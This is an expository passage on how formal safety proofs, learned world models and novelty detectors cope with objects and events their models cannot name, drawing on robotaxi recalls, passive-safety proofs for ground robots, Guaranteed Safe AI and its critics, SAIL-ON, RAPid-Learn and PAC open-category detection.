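Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 units, described an update to the collision software that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update amounts to a more cautious default for at least this kind of collision, although the company did not explain how the software would identify one. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal.

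Koopman recommended more broadly that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. In this case, remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, and one of them could see and hear the bumps as the car moved. The staff had a term for what was happening, but the car had already started to drive.

After the Warsaw accident, the commission asked Airbus to study whether crews could have an emergency control for the spoilers and reversers that bypasses the software's condition. This would let the pilots' judgement override the sensors without adding a term or an assumption. In this accident, the pilots' judgement was also mistaken, because they thought both landing gears were on the ground when only the right one had registered, but acting on it would probably have slowed the aircraft sooner. The commission also recommended that Lufthansa's manual include a correction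 to the landing distance for approaches flown faster because of wind shear. That makes an assumption explicit, but in the manual rather than in the software.

A cautious default also has drawbacks. Koopman told Fortune (2025) after the San Francisco power cut that companies generally program driverless cars to stop when the software is unsure. The stopped cars helped block the city's streets. Koopman had earlier suggested that criticism of stranded robotaxis might explain why Cruise's car moved out of the way so quickly after a collision. Neither staying put nor pulling over is the safe choice in every situation, so the software still needs terms that tell situations apart.

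Software updates can also cause failures unrelated to novelty. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the incident covers only software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release. School buses are ordinary traffic and the car had slowed for this one, so the dates suggest that the August release introduced the fault.

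## Proofs that cover objects the model cannot name

The Cruise robotaxi drove off with a woman underneath it partly because its software could describe an impact only as front, rear, left side or right side. A rule against moving while anything is touching the car would have covered her without a new term. Similarly, a proof cannot mention an object its designers never thought of, but it may still cover that object by making a claim about everything of a very broad kind, or about every outcome a model leaves open. The proof still needs an assumption about whatever the claim covers, and the machine usually has to behave more cautiously.

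### Any obstacle below a top speed

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that a wheeled robot can avoid obstacles without any information about what they are. Their model represents an obstacle only by its position and velocity. The obstacle can move in any direction and change its velocity at every control cycle, as long as its speed never exceeds a limit V. A person, a dog and a runaway trolley all fit this description, and so does an animal that no image classifier was trained to recognize. The model doesn't fix the number of obstacles. In each cycle it picks one obstacle's position arbitrarily, and the proof holds for every possible choice, including the nearest obstacle.

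The guarantee, which roboticists call *passive safety*, is

v ≠ 0 → d > 0

where v is the robot's speed and d is its distance from the obstacle. In words, the robot never touches an obstacle while it is moving. An obstacle can still run into it once it has stopped.

To keep this guarantee, the robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if

d > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here b is the robot's braking rate, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The robot needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, and the obstacle can come Vv/b closer while it does. The remaining terms allow for one cycle of full acceleration before the robot can react. If the condition fails, the robot brakes along its current curve, which an earlier check found to be safe. ModelPlex can turn the same condition into a check on another planner's decisions.

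Three assumptions remain: the obstacle stays below V, it moves continuously, and the robot detects it. A load that drops off a lorry breaks the second, because in a two-dimensional model it appears suddenly, possibly closer than the robot's stopping distance. A glass door could break the third if the robot's laser passes through it. Mitsch and colleagues allow for sensors that misplace the robot by a bounded amount, but not for an obstacle that the sensors miss entirely. The woman under the robotaxi was at distance zero, so the condition would have kept the car still, but only if a sensor had detected her.

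### What the breadth costs

The limit V must be at least as high as the speed of the fastest thing the robot might meet. The table below shows the effect on a robot that can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared and decides every 0.05 seconds. Mitsch and colleagues give the figures in the first row, and the others follow from their formula.

| Obstacles' top speed V | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Top speed 1.25 m from an obstacle | Top speed 0.25 m from an obstacle |
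|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing moves) | 0.61 m | 1.48 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 1.71 m | 0.77 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 3.91 m | 0.29 m/s | cannot start |

The two right-hand columns represent a corridor and a doorway. If people may jog past at 3 metres per second, the robot is safe in the doorway only because it never moves. To travel at walking pace while allowing for a dog running at 10 metres per second, it would need almost 12 metres of clear space.

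Passive safety also causes unnecessary stops because it treats all directions alike. If an obstacle is close behind the robot, the robot must stop even when it could drive away. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define a version that makes the robot responsible only for obstacles in its field of view, provided it can always stop within the area it has seen. This version avoids the unnecessary stops by assuming that everything outside the field of view keeps clear of the robot, but a dog running up from behind may not.

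Stronger guarantees also need more assumptions. A passively safe robot can stop in front of someone who has no time to avoid it. To rule this out, Mitsch and colleagues require the robot to leave enough room for the obstacle to stop as well, which adds V²/2b_o + τV to the distance. This assumes that the obstacle reacts within time τ and can brake at a rate of at least b_o. Most people and cars meet these assumptions, but a runaway trolley can't react or brake, so the stronger guarantee no longer covers it.

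Progress is even harder to guarantee. To prove that the robot can get across an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues have to assume that the obstacle never slows below some minimum speed. Otherwise it could stop in the middle and block the robot forever, as a wall built across the road would. An arbitrary obstacle can always prevent the robot from arriving, even though it cannot make the robot drive into it.

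### Leaving outcomes open

A model can also cover a cause it doesn't name by allowing several results for the same action, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*. The results have no probabilities attached, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Platzer considers nondeterminism essential for machines that share the world with others, because nobody knows exactly when the car in front will speed up or slow down.

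Damm and Finkbeiner show when a proof about such a model survives the addition of detail. Their models are graphs in which each node is a state of the world and each edge is a step, labelled with the values of the variables that permit it. A variable outside the perimeter can take any value at every node and on every edge. To compare a refined model with a simpler one, they look for a *simulation relation*, a pairing of the refined model's states with the simple model's states that meets three conditions:

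- The two starting states form a pair.
- In each pair, the refined state allows only values that the simple state also allows.
- Whenever the refined model can take a step from a paired state, the simple model can take a step with the same values from the partner state, and the two steps lead to another pair.

Starting from the first pair and applying the last condition repeatedly matches any run of the refined model to a run of the simple one. A property that holds on every run of the simple model therefore holds on every run of the refined one, without a new proof. A claim that some run exists does not carry over. For example, a car in the simple driver-assistance model can ignore a warning and stay safe, but in the refined model, which gives a warning only when the obstacle is in the car's own lane, no car can do so.

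To apply the result to a real road, the designer has to assume that the road is a refinement of the simple model. In the simple model, braking always keeps the car safe unless a tyre bursts. On an oily road, a car can brake on sound tyres and still hit the obstacle. The simple model has no step to match this, so no simulation relation exists and the proof does not apply. If the model allowed braking to fail for no stated reason, it would cover oil, ice and everything else that affects braking, but it could no longer show that a car with sound tyres is safe if it brakes.

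### Doing no worse than any alternative

A model loose enough to cover every cause of failure may leave no strategy that always succeeds. Damm and Finkbeiner respond with a relative notion of correctness. Their driver-assistance system has two objectives: to stay safe and, with lower priority, to avoid braking. They compare three strategies, with these results in the refined model:

| What happens | Never brake | Brake on a warning | Always brake |
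|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle in the car's lane | safe, no braking | safe, no braking | safe, but brakes |
| Obstacle in the car's lane, tyres sound | unsafe | safe, but brakes | safe, but brakes |
| Obstacle in the car's lane, tyre bursts | unsafe | may be unsafe | may be unsafe |

No strategy guarantees safety, because a tyre may burst. But braking on a warning does at least as well as the other strategies in every row. Damm and Finkbeiner call this *remorsefree dominance*. A strategy t dominates a strategy s if, for every sequence of disturbances, each run that t can produce is at least as good as some run that s can produce.

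For the simple model, they report that neither "never brake" nor "brake on a warning" dominates, because the obstacle may be in the other lane and the car would have braked unnecessarily. Under their formal definition, however, "brake on a warning" dominates "never brake". A car that ignores a warning can crash in the simple model, so "never brake" always has some run that does no better than braking on a warning. Their verdict does fit their stricter test for judging models, which requires a strategy that remains dominant in every refinement. A model that has such a strategy is *optimal*. The model with lanes is optimal, but the simple model is not, because one possible refinement puts the obstacle in the other lane.

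Damm and Finkbeiner give an algorithm that decides whether a model is optimal. If it is, no further detail about the world, including variables that nobody has thought of, will show that the designer should have chosen a different strategy from the same class.

The result covers only refinements that the model simulates, so it does not cover oil. A dominant strategy may also fail often, as long as no alternative would have done better under the same disturbances. The definition also favours caution based on better information. In another of Damm and Finkbeiner's examples, an aircraft approaches an airport in shear winds. An autopilot without a wind sensor continues the approach and may land or crash, while one with a sensor aborts. They argue that aborting should count as dominant, although it rules out a lucky landing.

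### Writing the requirement in sensor readings

Seshia removes the unknown variables from the formulas altogether. Let x_E be the state of the environment, for which the designer may not even have a list of variables. Let x_S be the state of the system, y its sensor readings and z its commands. The real requirement, Φ*, depends on x_S and x_E. The substitute, Φ, depends only on x_S, y and z. Write Σ for the sensor model, the set of possible sequences of readings. Seshia's Proposition 1 states the link that he requires between Φ and Φ*:

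*In every environment consistent with Σ, a system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ\*.*

Despite its name, this is a condition that the designer has to establish for each system, not a theorem that Seshia proves. The next step is to find an assumption Ψ, again written only in x_S, y and z, such that the system satisfies Ψ → Φ. Seshia calls this *introspective environment modelling* because the analysis starts from the system's own controller and sensors and works out which environments the system can handle. If both steps succeed, the system meets the real requirement in every environment that is consistent with Σ and satisfies Ψ, whatever objects that environment contains.

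Seshia expects realistic sensor models to be easier to build than models of the environment, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. That is a good reason to prefer this approach, but the proof then depends entirely on Σ. By the earlier argument about indistinguishable histories, Σ has to rule out any object that leaves the readings exactly as they would be on an empty road.

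In Seshia's example of a car passing a line of slower ones, the substitute requires a gap, throughout a time window τ, to every object that the scanner detects, including a fallen load. The assumption is less general:

□[0,Δ] (v_A < 1) ∧ (v_B < 0.5)

where Δ is the few milliseconds between sensor samples, and v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds of the two nearest cars in the next lane, in metres per second. A load that lands in front of the automated car leaves both speeds unchanged, so the assumption holds while the car drives into it. A condition on every object the scanner detects within the braking distance would do better. It could require the object to move sideways too slowly to enter the lane before the automated car gets there. Any load already lying in the lane would break this condition immediately, though the alarm would still be too late if the load had landed 30 metres ahead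 of a car that needs 40 to stop.

### Two seconds or four

Seshia's example also has a numerical error. He gives the car 2 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second in 40 metres, but that is the time it takes to cover 40 metres without braking. He sets τ to 2 seconds for the same reason. A car that brakes uniformly to a stop averages 10 metres per second, so it needs 4 seconds. After 2 seconds of braking, it has covered 30 metres and is still travelling at 10 metres per second.

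The mistake affects the speed limits for cars A and B. Seshia assumes lanes 3 metres wide and vehicles at most 2 metres wide, so two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes are 1 metre apart. He doesn't state how far ahead A and B are, but his limits follow if A is 20 metres ahead, B is 40 metres ahead, and the automated car never slows down. It then reaches A after 1 second and B after 2, so A has 1 second to close the 1-metre gap and B has 2.

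A braking car takes longer to arrive, which gives the others more time to drift into its path. Over the same distances, it reaches A after about 1.2 seconds and B after 4, so the limits on sideways speed should be about 0.85 and 0.25 metres per second. Suppose a car 35 metres ahead drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, below the limit of about 0.57 the constant-speed calculation gives for that distance. It closes the sideways gap after 2 seconds, and the braking car hits it at about 7 metres per second.

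A monitor would not have caught this, because it would have correctly checked the sideways speeds against limits that were too high. Seshia describes the manual reasoning as tedious even for this small example and wants algorithms to produce the assumptions. He gives an algorithm for controllers with finitely many states, in a simplified setting where a road consists of numbered squares and car A must keep car B in view. The algorithm first searches for a controller that works whatever the other cars do. If there is none, it draws a graph of how the other cars can force a failure. It then cuts the graph between the starting states and the failures, at least T steps before any failure, and the assumption rules out every edge it cuts. With T = 1, for example, the assumption rules out car C moving up to block A's view at the same moment as B moves ahead.

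This avoids arithmetic slips, but it reduces the environment to the squares the cars occupy. Seshia acknowledges that the method does not scale easily to large problems and that its sensor model is highly simplified.

### Adding terms to a finished proof

Engineers often add terms after an incident, as Waymo did when it gave its cars more context about power cuts. They then need to know whether existing theorems still hold. Let w be a trace in the enlarged vocabulary, and let w|old be what remains after deleting everything that the old vocabulary cannot express. For a sentence φ in the old vocabulary,

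w ⊨ φ if and only if w|old ⊨ φ

where ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, new terms make no difference to whether an old sentence is true. Institution theory, a branch of logic that studies what different logical systems have in common, calls this the *satisfaction condition* and requires it of every system it covers.

Suppose an old proof established that every trace satisfying the assumption A satisfies the guarantee G. If w|old satisfies A, it satisfies G, and by the condition above, w satisfies G too. The theorem therefore still holds however many new terms are added, as long as the richer world, restricted to the old terms, satisfies the old assumptions. A simulation relation is one way to show this for all runs at once.

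Recording a new kind of event can change whether a temporal formula holds. Suppose a controller must grant each request at the next step, and an engineer starts recording a car's horn. In the trace "request, horn, grant", the grant no longer comes next. The formula keeps its original meaning only if the software removes the horn from the trace before checking. The cruise-control guarantee avoids this problem because it uses only □ and ◇.

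New terms usually come with new rules, which may add assumptions about the old terms. An enlarged theory is a *conservative extension* if it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Suppose an engineer adds the term `object_on_road` to the cruise-control specification, with the rule that `safe` is absent whenever an object is on the road. This extension is conservative, because any old trace remains possible if no object appears. If the engineer adds a second rule, that an object appears at some point on every journey, the two rules together imply that `safe` is absent at some point on every journey. That is a new claim about the old environment, and it may be false.

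The theorem covers only the agent that the engineers verified. If they add a plan that uses `object_on_road`, they have a different agent and need a new proof.

A theorem can also remain true without being useful. When a load falls in front of the cruise-control car and the engine publishes nothing, the old guarantee still holds even if the car crashes, because it concerns only the car's beliefs. The ground robot's guarantee is better because it concerns distance from any obstacle. But it still permits the robot to park in front of a fire exit, because positions and speeds alone cannot express the harm of blocking an exit. The designer would need a term for exits and a new guarantee about them.

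### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods to AI systems far more general than cars and robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Its definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate them.

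Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At the lowest level, there is no explicit model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Learned simulators come next, followed by models audited by human experts, and then models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. At the highest level, the specification has to hold in all possible worlds. A system can combine levels, with strict models of its own hardware and looser ones of society. To model people, they suggest using nondeterminism, where the model allows each person a set of possible behaviours and the verifier checks them all.

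If everything a machine can affect obeys known laws of physics, a model written in those laws leaves out no objects, because a deer and a fallen load are both made of particles. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within the conditions where the laws are known to be accurate. They point out that even a perfect model of the dynamics could not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone. The designer would still have to describe those cells and define harm in physical terms. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the computation to be immensely complex.

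They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The first is that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, that bound is 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. The formula is correct, but ε has to include the chance that the model lacks a term, and nobody can calculate that chance from the model.

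Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a dangerous plan needs an accurate forecast of only one course of events, whereas a safety proof has to cover all of them. Their third reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is true and an advantage, but it applies only to the assumptions someone has written down, and the choice of terms remains an unstated assumption.

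Critics have mainly questioned whether such models can be both sound and useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online post defending the position paper, singles out an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive criticisms. In a discussion of the post, one commenter called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. An over-approximation is vacuous if it allows so much that nothing useful follows from it. For example, if the model allows obstacles to move fast enough, the ground robot in the doorway has no permitted movement.

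Another commenter on the post asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Nondeterminism works for pedestrians because a car's safety depends on where they can be, and physical limits on speed bound that. But an AI system that talks to people can do harm by persuading them. If its model lets a person do anything after reading any message, the verifier has to reject every message. To avoid this, the designer must assume limits on how people respond to words, and no one has a bound for that comparable to a top speed. This seems to be the strongest objection to using the approach on general-purpose assistants, though it is much weaker against narrow systems.

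Other disagreements are partly about what the approach claims. One criticism is that its advocates expect to guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex software in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't depend on this, because the specification may itself include probabilities of harm. The commenter who dismissed over-approximations thought run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That would be right if the guarantee were unconditional, but it depends on the world model's assumptions, which may hold only part of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to be open to auditing or monitoring at run time. For a self-driving car, they propose monitors that check the assumptions, and a backup system that maintains a smaller core of requirements when the assumptions fail. These monitors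 help with broken assumptions, but they don't solve the problem of objects the model has no terms for.

Defenders also point out that the research programme is young and that funders, including the British agency ARIA, are paying for projects that will test it. Dalrymple and colleagues think some narrow applications are within reach, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The input to a synthesiser is a sequence drawn from a handful of letters, so a model can describe every possible input, which no model of a car's surroundings can do. But the list of pathogens is incomplete, so a synthesiser proved unable to make anything on it could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had identified. Better theorem provers, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to supply, would make the proof easier but would not identify the missing pathogens.

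By 2026 the same question had arisen over learned world models for cars and robots. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) do not discuss Guaranteed Safe AI, but they argue that if a model's hypotheses do not include a hazard, better calibrated probabilities will not recover it. In their example, a car turning left across traffic has to consider a pedestrian hidden behind an obstruction. If the model has discarded the obstruction, no later risk calculation can account for the pedestrian.

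They propose training the model to keep whatever could change the car's decision, however unlikely, and making safety claims conditional on assumptions that the car checks as it drives. They offer this as a research direction and have not tested it. The checks they list include whether observations are recent, whether the model applies to the current conditions and whether a backup manoeuvre is possible. All of these checks could pass while the car is heading towards an object that its model does not represent, if the object has changed none of those conditions.

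## Detecting novelty without a proof

Machine-learning researchers also build agents that detect novelty, usually without proving anything about the agents' behavior. Some agents notice when a plan has stopped working, and others measure how much an input differs from their training data. Because neither kind relies on a contract's list of events, either may react to a fallen load that a monitor derived from the contract would miss. Researchers have to use experiments and statistics to show how often these agents detect novelty and how often they raise false alarms.

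### What counts as novel

The announcement of SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA (2019), lists four things an AI system should do when the world changes: recognise the change, characterise it, adapt its response, and update its model of the world. US Navy slides by Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022) quote the programme's definition of novelty, which covers situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions.

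This definition merges broken assumptions with missing terms. Violating an explicit assumption is always the first kind of novelty, but violating an implicit one can be either kind. In the cruise-control system, one more constraint would let a monitor check the unwritten assumption that no driver presses both pedals at once. To check that nothing falls off lorries, the monitor would need a new term and a sensor to measure it.

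The broad definition suits a programme about learning systems, many of which have no written assumptions. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, count a sudden change as novel if it lies outside the training data or violates the designer's assumptions. A learning system's training data thus plays a similar role to a verified agent's vocabulary.

A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. The levels describe what changed in the world, not whether a particular agent has a term for it.

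Boult and colleagues define novelty separately in the world, in the agent's observations and in its internal state. For the world and the observations, a *dissimilarity* function measures how far a new state lies from everything the agent has met, and the state is novel if that distance exceeds a threshold. The agent identifies a novelty if its internal state falls in a set N that stands for "this is new". Something can be novel under one definition but not another. For example, a load behind a bend is new in the world before any sensor detects it, and a sensor fault can produce a novel observation when nothing in the world is new.

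Their example is CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The world includes gravity, the masses, the pole's length and the force of each push. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. To compare an old world with a new one, Boult and colleagues start both from the same observed state, apply the action that is best in the old world, and compute

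(next observation in the old world − next observation in the new world)²

Boult and colleagues average this dissimilarity over the states that the agent meets in the new world. In CartPole, the average grew steadily as they changed the force of the push or added a sideways force. But the best agent for the old world usually kept the pole up just as well in the new one, and did worse only at extremes, such as a push too weak to counter gravity. A detector based on dissimilarity alone would therefore raise many alarms over harmless changes in CartPole, so they measure *regret* separately, as the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action.

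The CartPole agent's model has a parameter for gravity, so it can represent a change in gravity. It would have no term for an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. Boult and colleagues mention this as a case where regret calculated from observations could differ from regret in the world.

Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, relate novelty to a set of hypotheses about what produces the observations. A program detects that the set is inadequate when the observations have ruled out every hypothesis in it. This never happens with a set as broad as the cruise-control model that allows all sixteen combinations. They also add a symbol, "?", for observations that match none of the known ones. The calculation can then include unknown observations, but the software still has to determine when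 to use the symbol. If it classifies a load as a stationary vehicle, it won't use "?".

### Learning a way past a failed plan

Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, define novelty almost exactly as a list of missing terms. Their agent starts with a set of entities E, predicates F, symbolic states S and operators O, where an operator is an action with stated preconditions and effects. A novelty is a tuple

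N = ⟨E′, F′, S′, O′⟩

of entities, predicates, states and operators that the agent does not know.

The agent lives in a 12-by-12 grid modelled on the game Minecraft, and its task is to make a pogo stick. It breaks trees for logs, turns logs into planks and planks into sticks, and makes a tree tap at a crafting table. The tap extracts rubber from a tree, and the agent combines rubber, planks and sticks into the pogo stick. In one test, Goel and colleagues add a rubber tree to the grid and make it the only source of rubber. The agent must now place the tap in front of the tree before extracting. It proceeds as follows:

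1. A planner finds a sequence of operators that leads to the pogo stick according to the old knowledge.
2. The agent carries out each operator and checks whether its stated effects came true. After `extract-rubber` it has no rubber, so the plan has reached an impasse.
3. If the agent has already learned a routine for this operator, it uses it. If not, it starts learning one by trial and error.
4. The software works out which states would let the plan continue. In these states, either the failed operator's effects hold or those of a suitable later operator do. Reaching one earns 1,000 points if a plan from there to the pogo stick still exists. If none exists, for example because the agent has wasted its materials, it loses 350 points and the attempt ends. Every other step costs one point.
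5. To speed up the search, the planner sometimes walks the agent to a randomly chosen new object first. When the agent tries actions at random, it favours new actions and the operator that failed.
6. Once the routine succeeds often enough, the agent stores it under the failed operator and returns to its plan.

The finished routine is to stand one block away from the rubber tree, place the tap in between, and extract. The agent's predicates cannot express "one block away from the tree", so a planner using only those predicates could not have found this routine. The next operator in the agent's plan is to break the rubber tree, which is unbreakable, so the agent reaches a second impasse and has to learn again.

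The routine that solves the problem is a *policy*, a function from sensor readings to actions. It has no stated preconditions or effects for a planner to reason about, so the agent hasn't added an operator to its vocabulary. Goel and colleagues describe turning the policy into an operator as difficult and were still working on it. In later work, Goel, Lymperopoulos and Scheutz describe an agent that can produce an explicit symbolic description of some novelties but may classify others only implicitly, which is enough to trigger a response.

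Goel and colleagues tested three versions of RAPid-Learn against two methods that transfer a trained policy to the changed world. The table compares the version that favours the least-tried of the new actions with the faster of the two transfer methods:

| What changed | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | Success afterwards | Transfer: steps to adapt | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new tree, with a tap placed in front of it | 28,500 | 95% | did not converge | n/a |
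| Trees need an axe, and the crafting table is on fire (axe and water already in hand) | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| Trees yield planks by scraping instead of logs | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

RAPid-Learn adapted 10 to 44 times faster than the transfer method wherever both succeeded. On the last test, the version with a bias towards new actions was less reliable after adapting than the transfer method. A simpler version without that bias adapted to the same test in 1,720 steps and succeeded 96% of the time.

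The experiments show that an agent can learn to use new things quickly, but they show less about how it would discover them. RAPid-Learn receives the new entities and actions as part of its input. Its simulated laser scanner reports the nearest object of each type from a list of all possible entities, including the rubber tree. Even the transfer methods were trained beforehand with blank slots in their inputs and outputs for whatever the designers would add. A car on a motorway would not receive an updated list that included "load".

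RAPid-Learn detects the change because a known effect fails to occur, which breaks an assumption that its model already has terms for. The monitor on the simulated rover used the same kind of evidence when the mast did not open. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation handles only novelties that make a plan fail. It would not react to a dangerous change that left the plan working.

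Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) found in *NovPhy* that some tests make detection too easy. They built novel tasks in the video game Angry Birds by applying eight novelties to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling. The usual solution fails in every novel task, so an agent can detect the novelty just by noticing the failure. Gamage and colleagues mainly wanted to measure adaptation, and human players did far better than the 11 agents in the study.

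An agent can learn through 28,500 steps of trial and error in these games only because its mistakes do no harm, whereas a car cannot learn about fallen loads by hitting them. Boult and colleagues argue that a method for generating novelties can never be complete, because the worlds it can construct are themselves a closed world.

### Responding before anything fails

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that responds to an unknown object using what it already knows. For example, a car might not recognise an object but still determine whether it is moving and whether it is on the road. If the object is moving, the car could wait for it to leave, and if it looks like a pig, the car could treat it as one. If the car has no useful description, it slows down as soon as possible by default. It can also ask its passenger,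 who might explain that a black patch on the road is tar. The passenger supplies a term the car lacks, much as a specialist does for the family doctor in Halpern and Rêgo's example.

All this depends on first noticing that the object is new. The framework gives each input x a novelty score, which is its distance from the nearest known class:

μ(x) = min(μ₁(x), …, μₖ(x))

Here μᵢ(x) is the distance from class i, which the software computes from its internal representation of x and of that class's training examples. An input can count as novel if μ(x) reaches a threshold γ. Ordinary objects set off alarms if γ is too low, and the car treats new objects as familiar if it is too high. The framework leaves the choice of γ to the application.

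### A threshold with a guarantee

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose such a threshold so that it provably catches most new objects. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the detection rate is close to the target with high probability.

In their example, biologists monitor the environment by classifying insects from freshwater samples. They have a clean set of labelled examples that contains only known species. They also have an unlabelled set from the field in which a share p of the insects belongs to unknown species, which Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues call *aliens*. An anomaly detector trained on the clean set gives every insect a score, which is higher for stranger insects.

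Let F₀(u), Fₐ(u) and Fₘ(u) be the shares of known species, aliens and the mixed set that score u or less. Nobody can measure Fₐ directly, because nobody knows which insects are aliens. But the mixed set contains known species and aliens in fixed proportions:

Fₘ(u) = (1 − p)F₀(u) + pFₐ(u)

Solving for Fₐ gives

Fₐ(u) = (Fₘ(u) − (1 − p)F₀(u)) / p

Suppose p is 10%, and 99% of the known insects and 89.6% of the mixed set score at or below some value u. Then Fₐ(u) = (0.896 − 0.9 × 0.99)/0.1 = 0.05. An alarm for every score above u would catch 95% of the aliens and wrongly flag 1% of the known insects.

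The division by p makes this sensitive to error. If sampling error had put Fₘ(u) at 0.906, only one percentage point higher, the estimated share of missed aliens would have been 15%. The number of examples required therefore rises steeply as aliens get rarer. Let q be the share of aliens that the threshold is set to miss, ε an allowance for sampling error, and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. If each of the two sets contains n examples, with

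n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − p)/p)²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least a share 1 − q − ε of future aliens. Setting q, ε and δ to 5% each promises a detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence. The formula then requires:

| Share of aliens in the mixed set | Examples needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 7,900 |
| 10% | about 315,000 |
| 1% | about 35 million |
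| one in a million | about 3.5 million billion |

These numbers are sufficient but may be more than necessary. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with nine measurements per example, where each alien differed in three or four of them. They aimed to catch 95% of aliens with sets of up to 10,000 examples. The method generally met that target when sets were large and aliens were many, but often missed it when sets were small or aliens were few.

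The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the anomaly detector is. A poor detector gives aliens and known species similar scores, so the threshold has to be lower to catch enough aliens. The detection rate stays the same, but more known species trigger false alarms.

The user must know p or an upper bound on it. Overestimating p is safe as long as the detector does not tend to score aliens lower than known species. In the insect example, a user who puts p at 20% would estimate that u misses 52% of aliens and choose a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms. Underestimating p raises the threshold, and the guarantee fails. An engineer could reasonably estimate p for insects by inspecting a sample of field data. But for loads on motorways, the estimate would itself depend on how often new types of object turn up.

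The other, more restrictive assumption is that future aliens come from the same distribution as the aliens in the mixed set, although their share may change. In effect, the biologists must already have collected the unknown species without labelling them, so the guarantee does not cover a species that arrives from another continent next year. For a car, the method can cover types of debris that its cameras have recorded and nobody has named, but not types missing from the recordings.

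### Why some assumption about aliens is necessary

The journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), still states that no algorithm can guarantee detection under general assumptions. A useful guarantee of this kind needs some assumption about aliens.

Take any rule that raises an alarm on certain inputs. Let r be the share of aliens that set it off and f the share of ordinary inputs that do. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that aliens and ordinary inputs give to any one set of inputs. Then

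r − f ≤ d

If aliens produce exactly the same inputs as ordinary objects, d is 0 and r cannot exceed f. This is the statistical version of the argument that a monitor gives the same verdict to two histories with the same trace. If a designer wants r to be at least 95% for every possible kind of alien, f must also be about 95%, because d is almost 0 for some kinds. For example, if the user of Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues' method knows nothing about p, the only safe upper bound on p is 100%, and the method raises an alarm on about 95% of all inputs.

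Assuming that aliens never look like ordinary objects helps, but a detector still learns what is ordinary from a finite sample. An input unlike anything in that sample could be an alien or a rare ordinary object, such as a lorry with an unusual paint scheme, and the detector cannot tell which from the sample alone. The designer has to assume a limit on ordinary inputs, for instance that they all lie within a certain distance of known ones. The detector will then miss any alien closer than that and raise a false alarm for any lorry further away.

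### Ordinary readings from a changed system

In some failures, each reading looks ordinary on its own. Suppose someone reconnects a car's steering the wrong way round. On roads that bend equally often in both directions, steering angles and turning rates keep their usual ranges and frequencies, but steering left now turns the car right. A detector that checks each reading against its usual distribution finds nothing odd, because the fault shows only in the relation between steering angle and turning rate.

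Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, call such cases unknown unknowns. They say these are situations absent from development and testing, which arise when the system's dynamics change but the distribution of its data does not. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Cyber-Physical Systems using Statistical Conformance*, use the term more broadly for scenarios that design and validation did not account for.

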